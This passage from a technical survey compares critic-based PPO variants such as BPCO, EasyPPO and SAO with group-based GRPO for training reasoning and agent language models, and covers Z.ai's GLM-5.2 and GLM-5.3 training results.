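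For a response with final reward $R$, predictions $v_1,\dots,v_T$ and average prediction $\bar v$, the critic's loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The second part penalizes any variation among the predictions within a response. If a correct response has predictions of 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Two predictions of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25, even if the chance of success really did jump between them. With unlimited data, the best predictions are still the true chances, because many responses pass through similar points and end differently. The penalty matters when the critic has seen too few responses to learn where the jumps occur. Training on neighboring tokens adds to the problem, because they share nearly all their context and so change the critic in nearly the same way.

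The remedy is to train the critic on only three widely spaced positions per response. The critic still makes predictions at every position, and the policy's loss function stays the same. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this reduced the critic's error within responses by 36% when measured 30% of the way through, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. Policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters also improved.

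*Start Classifying* (2026) also changes only how the critic learns. The critic assigns probabilities to a series of reward ranges and uses the average over these ranges as its prediction. Its predictions were more accurate on partial solutions, and the policies trained with it beat PPO and DAPO on mathematics and search tasks with models of 4 to 7 billion parameters.

### One response per prompt

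A good critic should make groups unnecessary, since it can predict the expected reward from the prompt alone. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) tested this in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* with a recipe called BPCO, which they developed on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% reward on these, so a failure suggests a fault in the optimizer rather than problems that are too hard. They started from standard settings with $\lambda=1$ and added one change at a time, using AIME 2025 to check whether the policy still did well on other problems.

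PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. Training became stable when Qi and colleagues used DPPO, which replaces PPO's clip with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability. With a limit of 0.1, a token at 1% could rise to 11% under DPPO, compared with 1.2% under PPO's usual clip. A token at 50% could rise to 60% under either method.

Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made even DPPO unstable, because errors in the critic's predictions then entered the policy's advantages. Qi and colleagues kept this setting as a stress test for the next changes:

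- They bounded the critic's predictions. An ordinary critic can predict 1.5 when the highest possible reward is 1, which gives even a correct response a negative advantage. BPCO passes the network's output $z$ through an arctangent, so that for rewards of 0 and 1 the prediction is $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan z$ and always lies between them.
- They trained the critic on final rewards, as VC-PPO does. With the bootstrapped target, the critic had seemed to explain almost all the variance while the policy remained unstable. It was largely predicting its own earlier predictions.
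- They stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. As a policy nears perfect scores, its advantages should shrink and the updates with them. If their standard deviation falls to 0.02, rescaling makes what is left, much of it noise, 50 times larger.

The last of these changes hardly affected the training reward but improved the AIME scores. BPCO also adopts VAPO's length-adaptive $\lambda$, with $\alpha=0.4$ instead of 0.05. The larger $\alpha$ raises the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage to about 8%. In the small test, the adaptive $\lambda$ trained faster than $\lambda=1$ and overfitted less than a fixed $\lambda=0.99$.

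Developers can also show the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees. This is legitimate because they discard the critic after training. The problem also determines the answer, so knowing it doesn't change the policy's true chance of success. It only makes that chance easier to predict, since the critic can compare a partial solution with the answer without having to solve the problem. Developers of agents for the video game StarCraft II had similarly let the critic see parts of the game that were hidden from the player.

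On the 1,460 problems, showing the critic the answer made it more accurate and helped the policy learn faster, but AIME scores peaked earlier and then fell. On a set of about 40,000 problems, where overfitting was less of a risk, showing the critic the answer also improved AIME scores. Full solutions helped modestly, though only 7,300 of these problems had one. In a task where a language model graded open-ended responses, showing the critic the grading criteria improved its predictions but not the policy.

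Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that removes its length and difficulty biases. Both methods used DPPO's limit and the same total number of responses, but Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt while BPCO sampled one. BPCO did better on the 40,000 problems. It also did better with one 30-billion-parameter model and about equally well with another. On the graded task, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

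The comparison matches the number of responses but doesn't account for the computation and memory the critic needs. BPCO also used 16 times as many prompts per batch, so some of its advantage could come from more varied problems rather than better credit assignment for individual tokens.

### Unfinished responses and uneven noise

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other causes of instability. The first involves responses that reach the length limit, which trainers often leave out because the rewards are a poor measure of the quality of unfinished reasoning. If the critic is also trained without them, it learns the average reward of finished responses only, and the policy then maximizes that average.

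Suppose one policy finishes 80% of its responses with an average reward of 0.6, and another finishes only 10% with an average of 0.9. If unfinished responses earn nothing, the overall rewards are 0.48 and 0.09, but filtering out unfinished responses makes the second policy look better. In an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model on open-ended programming problems, filtering the data for both the policy and the critic pushed the share of unfinished responses toward 100% while the reward for finished ones rose.

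EasyPPO leaves unfinished responses out of the policy's update but keeps them in the critic's. In the example, the first policy's baseline becomes 0.48, so finished responses have an average advantage of +0.12 and the update makes finishing more likely.

The second cause is that rewards vary much more for some prompts than for others. Near the end of the network, the expected squared size of the critic's gradient is proportional to the critic's squared prediction error plus the variance of the reward. If a policy solves a problem half the time, the variance is 0.25. A critic that is off by 0.05 has a squared error of 0.0025, so noise in the reward contributes 100 times as much to this quantity as the error the critic needs to correct. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits the critic's batch into four parts, so an extreme gradient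 that triggers the limit on update size weakens the learning signal from only a quarter of the responses.

Zhou and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each method on three tasks. All of their PPO runs used $\lambda=1$ for the critic and trained it for 30 steps before updating the policy:

| Method | Open-ended programming | AIME 2024 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
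| PPO, unfinished responses left out of the policy update | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| Classification critic from *Start Classifying* | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO, without the extra loss on correct responses | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO's lead on AIME is small, and the table reports one run per method and task. There is better evidence that EasyPPO is more stable, since none of its three runs on the programming task collapsed, while two of three did with the second method in the table.

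In the other rows, VAPO lost to PPO on two of the three tasks, although it had beaten plain PPO by 55 points in ByteDance's experiments. The new PPO baseline already trained its critic on final rewards after a warm-up, which removed most of the earlier difference between the two methods. The classification critic beat PPO only on search.

### Which results isolate the critic

These recipes differ in how much they change besides the critic and the advantages computed from it:

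| Recipe | Other changes | Comparison without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO | none | GRPO, same setup |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | different data, no KL penalty | DeepSeek's published GRPO result |
| VAPO | clip limit, averaging, extra loss, groups of 16 | DAPO's and DeepSeek's published results |
| AsyPPO | ignored tokens, altered bonus for variety | GRPO |
| BPCO | DPPO in place of PPO's clip, in every run | Dr. GRPO, equal number of responses |
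| EasyPPO | unfinished responses left out of the policy update | none |

VC-PPO is the clearest evidence that bad training caused the failures. It uses the same policy loss as PPO, yet accuracy rose from 5.6% to more than 40%. The three-position critic of Li and colleagues is an equally clean test, though it started from a PPO run that already worked.

Whether a repaired critic beats a group average is less certain. VC-PPO beat one on AIME but not on science or programming questions, and BPCO's results range from a tie to a clear lead. Apart from BPCO, the methods whose group sizes are known didn't reduce sampling, so they needed both a critic and groups of responses. Hu and colleagues used 64 responses per prompt, VAPO used 16, and EasyPPO, which needs groups to measure the noise, used 16 or 32.

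BPCO's success also doesn't show that standard PPO works. Every method in its main comparisons used DPPO, so the comparisons are a fair test of the critic but don't test PPO's clipped loss. Training with that loss had collapsed in the first step of the small test, and Qi and colleagues did not report whether their later fixes would have prevented the collapse. Open-Reasoner-Zero and EasyPPO both trained successfully with PPO's loss, but they updated the policy only once per batch, so the clipping had no effect.

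## Long agent tasks and the return of PPO in 2026

In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model for long coding projects, which it had trained with a critic. Its earlier GLM models had used GRPO, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai made the change for agent tasks, in which a model works in many steps, such as running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next.

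### Why group comparison fits long tasks badly

GLM-5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, five times as large as GLM-5.1's, as SemiAnalysis notes. Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), describes test projects that last from hours to tens of hours. A long enough project fills any context window, so Z.ai trained the model with context compaction. When the window fills up, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. One attempt at a task then becomes several segments, each starting from a different text.

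GRPO needs several responses to the same prompt. Suppose one attempt finishes within a single context, while another compacts its context three times and is split into four segments. The third segment starts from a summary that the other attempt never had, so nothing in the other attempt can serve as its baseline. A trainer could still compare the final rewards of the two attempts and give every segment its attempt's advantage, but this would reinforce a summary that left out a crucial detail as strongly as the later work that made up for the omission.

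A critic can score each segment from its own context, and GAE can continue across segment boundaries. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 just before the model writes its summary and 0.4 once the model has to work from it. With $\lambda=0$, the advantages of the summary's tokens add up to −0.2, so training discourages such summaries even in attempts that eventually succeed.

GRPO also causes delays because it can't use any attempt in a group until the slowest one finishes. Agent tasks vary widely in length, so laboratories often train asynchronously, with some accelerators generating rollouts while others update the policy. If seven attempts take ten minutes, the eighth takes an hour and the trainer updates the policy every five minutes, the first seven become ten updates older while they wait for the eighth.

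### How SAO works

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, described the method behind GLM-5.2's agent training, which they call SAO. The researchers are at Tsinghua University, and the two lead authors did the work as interns at Z.ai. SAO samples one rollout per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. This removes the wait for a group but leaves the critic as the only source of a baseline, so much of the method is about making the critic accurate:

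- The critic gets two updates for every update of the policy, so that it can keep up as the policy changes.
- The critic's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stay frozen during reinforcement learning. In early experiments, the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly because of these layers.
- Before reinforcement learning, the critic trains on a much larger set of data than in earlier work.
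- The critic learns from final rewards, and the policy uses VAPO's length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha=1.5$. The final reward then has a weight of about 0.51 in the first token's advantage, compared with two billionths in VAPO.

In an agent task, the model's own tokens alternate with text from tools, such as error messages or the contents of a file. SAO computes advantages only for the model's tokens and links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

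$$\delta=r+\gamma V(\text{start of next action})-V(\text{last token of this action}).$$

If the critic predicts 0.4 before the last token of a test command and 0.7 after the model has seen the tests pass, the command's last token has an error of +0.3. Hou and colleagues say this filters out the randomness of the environment, but it does so only partly, because the prediction of 0.7 depends on what the tool returned, and a lucky result still raises the advantage. SAO skips the critic's predictions in the middle of tool output, where the policy makes no choices. With a fixed $\lambda$ below 1, this also keeps long outputs from weakening the effect of later rewards.

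The last component deals with stale tokens. In asynchronous training, the policy can change several times during a rollout, so different tokens come from different versions. Computing PPO's usual ratio would mean keeping all those versions. SAO instead stores each token's probability when the model generates it and uses the ratio $\rho_t$ of the current probability to the stored one:

$$L^{\text{SAO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(\rho_t)\,\hat A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big],\qquad f(\rho)=\begin{cases}\rho&\text{if }1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}<\rho<1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

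The accepted range was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for coding. PPO's clip is one-sided, so PPO still acts on a token whose probability has moved in the opposite direction to its advantage. If a token with an advantage of −0.2 has become 20 times as likely since the model generated it, PPO pushes its probability down with a weight of 20 × 0.2 = 4. A few such tokens can dominate an update. SAO avoids this by ignoring them, but that leaves them uncorrected.

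### What the critic adds to SAO

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. For mathematics, the model could run Python code and was first trained on examples from a larger model. For coding, it had up to 300 turns to fix a real software issue from SWE-bench Verified. Each batch had 128 rollouts, with SAO using one rollout for each of 128 prompts and GRPO using eight for each of 16 prompts.

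| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO with SAO's mask | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4% | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3% | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3% | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | – | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and the table gives its scores from before the collapse. With the mask, GRPO trained stably. On all four mathematics tests, adding the mask to GRPO raised accuracy by more than switching from masked GRPO to SAO did. Better handling of stale tokens therefore helped asynchronous training more than adding a critic did.

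SAO's remaining lead of about four points in mathematics is consistent across the tests. It appeared only after about 400 steps, around when the critic updated twice per batch became clearly more accurate than one updated once. The coding result is weaker evidence. The 2.8-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is 14 of 500 tasks. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference would be almost 3 points, or somewhat less because both models faced the same tasks.

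The researchers also changed or removed parts of SAO:

| Variant | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per batch | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Critic's attention layers also trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO, without the mask | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards in place of the critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

Of the two changes to the critic's training, freezing attention adds almost seven points on AIME but almost nothing on BeyondAIME, while the second critic update helps more on BeyondAIME. VAPO, which has a critic but no mask, collapsed after about 90 steps, so a critic alone did not make asynchronous training stable.

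The last row is the strongest evidence for the critic. A running average of past rewards is the obvious low-compute baseline when there is only one rollout per prompt, but training with it left the model performing about as well as before reinforcement learning. The average tends to lag behind an improving policy because it includes rewards from when the policy was weaker. This result shows that training on single rollouts needs a good baseline. It is weaker evidence that a critic beats a group of rollouts, which supplies a fresh average for every prompt.

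Hou and colleagues also tried giving every token in a step the same advantage, which should reduce noise in the critic's predictions. After 400 steps, the better of two such versions reached 87.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% for token-level advantages. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had found the opposite in *Turn-PPO*, where treating each turn as one action improved PPO, which was already more robust than GRPO on tasks with many turns. But their tasks were a simulated online shop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where a turn corresponds to a natural move such as a click or a push. A turn in mathematics with Python can contain a long chain of reasoning, some of it right and some wrong, so a single advantage for the whole turn loses more information.

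### In what sense SAO is PPO

SAO has a critic, GAE and fresh samples, but it replaces the clipped loss with a mask. It is therefore PPO as Wei and colleagues use the name, but not in the narrower sense that requires the clipped loss. The critic and GAE, which work on reasoning models had dropped, returned in 2026 without the clipped loss that Schulman and colleagues had introduced in 2017.

### SAO without its pretrained critic

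Other laboratories can't fully reproduce SAO because neither its pretrained critic nor the procedure for building it is public. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese retailer JD.com therefore tested SAO with a critic that started as a copy of the policy and trained alone for only ten steps. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and averaged its accuracy on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

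| Method, after 500 steps | Mathematics in a single response | Mathematics with Python over many turns |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| SAO without critic pretraining | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Li2SAO | 67.0% | 64.6% |

Without the pretrained critic, SAO beat GRPO only on the task with many turns, and only slowly. It trailed GRPO by six points after 100 steps with Python, and by 11 points after 200 steps on single responses. When policy updates began, the variance of the critic's errors was about four times the variance of the rewards on single responses and about six times with Python. A constant prediction would have been more accurate, so the policy was learning partly from the critic's errors.

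Li2SAO first trains the policy with GRPO's advantages on groups of eight responses. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict how far above or below its group's average each response's reward will be. The critic can't reduce its prediction error by recognizing easy problems, which had made earlier critics look more accurate than they were. Training switches to single rollouts once the critic reliably ranks successful responses above failed ones, which took about 140 steps.

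The results suggest that SAO's advantage depends on both the task and how the critic is prepared. But the leads are small. SAO without pretraining beat GRPO by 1.4 points, which is little more than one problem out of 90.

### Batch size decides many comparisons

Most comparisons of critics with groups use a single batch size, such as 128 rollouts for SAO. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University showed that which method performs better can depend on the batch size. They used the same loss for both methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The other runs trained small networks to swing up a pendulum or make a simulated two-legged robot run, which takes little enough compute to repeat many times.

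For their longest tasks, the researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model type commands in a computer terminal, with a limit of 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per task. Hidden tests determined the reward. GRPO sampled 16 rollouts per task, and PPO sampled one. The researchers ran PPO with two values of $\alpha$, the setting for the length-adaptive $\lambda$. With a higher $\alpha$, PPO relies less on the critic's later predictions. The model's average score on two sets of terminal tasks started at 18.0%, and the table gives the averages after 200 updates.

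| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points with smaller batches, but the lead disappeared at a batch size of 2,048. Each of these results comes from one training run. The researchers evaluated each trained model eight times, which measures random variation in testing but not in training. They repeated the mathematics runs with three random seeds and found the same pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model and four rollouts per update, the best version of PPO scored 43.0% and GRPO scored 40.3%. With 4,096 rollouts, the scores were 48.2% and 48.1%.

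The number of updates was fixed, so larger batches required more rollouts and more computation. In one comparison on the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts did about as well as GRPO with 512 and needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Including pretraining, a single PPO run would need about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 rollouts, by contrast, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

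The setup may have favored PPO at small batch sizes. A batch of 128 attempts contains 128 different tasks for PPO but only eight for GRPO, which attempts each task 16 times. GRPO also ignored groups whose rewards were all equal and did not replace them, whereas DAPO does. Groups of 16 were close to the best size for GRPO in checks on mathematics and the simulated robot, but the terminal tasks had no such check. PPO's critics also had access to the hidden tests, though giving the critic similar information in mathematics changed accuracy by less than a point.

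### Noise and bias in the update

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely each method's updates point in the direction of the true policy gradient $g$. Let $\hat g$ be the estimate from one rollout and $\hat g_B$ the average over a batch of $B$ rollouts. Two quantities describe a method:

$$c=\cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\,g\big),\qquad \nu=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}.$$

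The alignment $c$ is 1 if the average estimate points exactly along the true gradient, and bias makes it smaller. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much single estimates scatter around their average. The expected cosine between a batch's update and the true gradient is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B,g)\big]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term $\nu/B$, but it can't raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$, while a critic lowers the noise scale to 1,000 and the alignment to 0.8:

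| Rollouts per update | Cosine for GRPO | Cosine for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 2,048 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In this example, GRPO overtakes PPO at about 4,300 rollouts. If PPO relied less on the critic, with an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 2,000, GRPO would need about 16,500 rollouts to overtake it. This matches the experiments, in which GRPO usually overtook versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic but often only tied with the others.

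On this account, longer rollouts can also be noisier, because each action adds a term to the rollout's gradient. If the reward is at most 1 and each term has an expected squared length of at most $C$, the gradient's variance for a horizon of $H$ actions is at most $CH$. On the simulated robot, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. On the pendulum task, GRPO needed 4 rollouts per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on the critic with 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200.

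The researchers could check the formula directly only on the control tasks, where they estimated the true gradient from about two million trajectories, and it predicted the cosines well there. On the robot, PPO always had the lower alignment, and it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. Language models train with stale samples and with the AdamW optimizer, which changes the direction of the update, so the formula applies to them less exactly. The terminal tasks differ from the mathematics problems in more than length, so the horizon alone may not explain the later tie on them.

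Most of the critic's benefit on the control tasks came from its use as a baseline. PPO with $\lambda=1$, which doesn't bootstrap, scored almost the same as PPO with $\alpha=1.5$, so assigning credit to individual actions through the critic's later predictions added very little.

### The case for a critic and the objections

The argument for returning to a critic is that rollouts take a lot of compute, horizons are long, and some environments give only one piece of feedback per prompt.

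Generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time in the terminal experiments, not counting the computers that ran the commands. When rollouts take this much compute, it makes sense to use more compute to learn from each one. But a laboratory with ample compute may still want thousands of rollouts per update, since this gave the best terminal scores for GRPO and close to the best for PPO. At that size, the critic added compute without improving scores. The critic's memory use also grows with the size of the policy. A critic as large as GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, would need about 12,000 GB at 16 bytes per trained parameter.

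Using a critic for long tasks rests on the premise that one reward at the end gives too little information about which of thousands of tokens mattered. A critic can supply this information only if it accurately estimates the value of unfinished work, which critics have often failed to do in mathematics. Trainers can also use extra samples to estimate how much individual steps contributed. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* describes a method that branches a rollout after tool calls, where the model is most uncertain, to identify which step made the difference. On 13 benchmarks, it outperformed methods that reward only whole rollouts. However, branching requires copying the state of the environment, which may be hard for a running software system.

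A critic may also help without assigning credit to individual tokens. *SPPO* (2026) uses a critic that makes one prediction for the whole response, and it needs only one sample per prompt. On mathematics, it matched methods that sample a group of responses per prompt. This supports using a critic as a baseline that requires less sampling, but it weakens the argument that long tasks need token-level credit.

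The case for a critic is clearest when a model gets feedback on only one response. A user reacts to one answer, and no one can restart the conversation 16 times from the same point. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which a language model judged the style and the preferred style changed twice. SAO adapted quickly each time, while a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline lagged. This argument applies less to most current agent training, which takes place in sandboxes that a trainer can reset as often as necessary. The simulation is also much simpler than real users' behavior.

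Scarce feedback doesn't always require a critic. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* derives a reward for each turn from the conversation's final outcome. In tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation, these rewards improved training with PPO, GRPO and RLOO. GRPO and RLOO have no critic, though they still need several conversations per prompt.

### GLM-5.3 and the closed laboratories

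Z.ai kept the critic for its next model, GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Scores rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, and from 19.4 to 42.5 on SWE-Marathon, which tests very long software projects.

These gains don't show how much the critic helped, because SAO trained both models. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai applied the earlier recipe to more, and more varied, environments. According to SiliconANGLE, a separate agent checked that the challenges could be solved before GLM-5.3 trained on them. Z.ai also made the probabilities in its generation and training software agree to about one part in ten million, according to SemiAnalysis. With so little mismatch, SAO's mask should mostly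 remove tokens generated by outdated versions of the model.

Z.ai changed the optimizer between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 63.5 to 81.0. But it also changed the architecture, lengthened the context and expanded its training on long coding tasks. The two GLM models show that critic-based training works at 750 billion parameters. Testing whether it works better than group-based training at that scale would require a GRPO run on the same tasks.

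It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made a similar change. The training descriptions in the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 don't name an optimizer, and both companies have since released newer models. Google used a REINFORCE variant for its open Gemma models in 2024, but it may train Gemini differently today.
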